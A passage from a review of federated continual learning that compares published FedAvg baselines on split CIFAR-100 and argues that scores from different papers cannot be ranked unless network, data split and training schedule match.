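Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods depend too much on resources for real deployment, and they recommend knowledge distillation (training a model to match an old model's outputs) when resources are tight. Their tests support this when memory is limited but not when computation is, because they found computation to be the main limit on distillation. They did not test Fed-A-GEM, which needs little extra computation but requires each client to store labelled examples. Scarce labels would therefore affect its reference gradient as well as its training.

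### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Published FedAvg scores on split CIFAR-100 vary widely, even though FedAvg should be the easiest method to reproduce because it has no protection against forgetting and few settings of its own.

| Source | Setting | Tasks | Clients | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakman and colleagues | task-incremental | 10 | 50–150, at most two classes each per task | 62.6% |
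| Dai and colleagues | task-incremental | 10 | 10, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 47.7% |
| Dai and colleagues | task-incremental | 5 | 10, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 50.6% |
| Shah and colleagues | task-incremental | 5 | 5, $\alpha = 10$ | 29.1% |
| Dai and colleagues | class-incremental | 10 | 10, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 8.8% |
| Cha and colleagues | class-incremental | 10 | 5, $\alpha = 0.5$, pretrained network | 15.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | class-incremental | 10 | 20, $\alpha = 100$ | 37.4% |
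| Dai and colleagues | class-incremental | 5 | 10, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 16.5% |
| FEDGRIT team | class-incremental | 5 | 16 | 43.2% |

Skew between clients does not explain the differences. Shah and colleagues used five tasks, as Dai and colleagues did in one test, and much milder skew, but their FedAvg score was 21 points lower. Shah and colleagues trained for ten rounds per task, Dai and colleagues for 20, and Bakman and colleagues for 1,000. On permuted MNIST with ten tasks, FedAvg scored 80.1% in Bakman and colleagues' experiments and 25.9% in Dai and colleagues'.

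Subtracting each paper's FedAvg score doesn't make results from different papers comparable. On CIFAR-100, FOT beat FedAvg by 4 points in its designers' test, 3 in Li and colleagues', 12 in Shah and colleagues', 21 in Dai and colleagues' and 26 in Cha and colleagues'. A new method's 10-point gain over FedAvg could therefore be larger or smaller than FOT's, depending on the experiment. Only methods run with the same network, data split and training schedule can be compared directly.

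Nguyen and colleagues give the same diagnosis and release *HERO*'s data splits, task orders and client selection schedules as files, so that other teams can test new methods on identical streams. *HERO*'s main comparison and the studies by the FEDGRIT team, Shah and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all omit Fed-A-GEM, so the evidence for Fed-A-GEM's gains comes from the team that designed it. Running it on *HERO*'s streams would be a simple way to check those gains.
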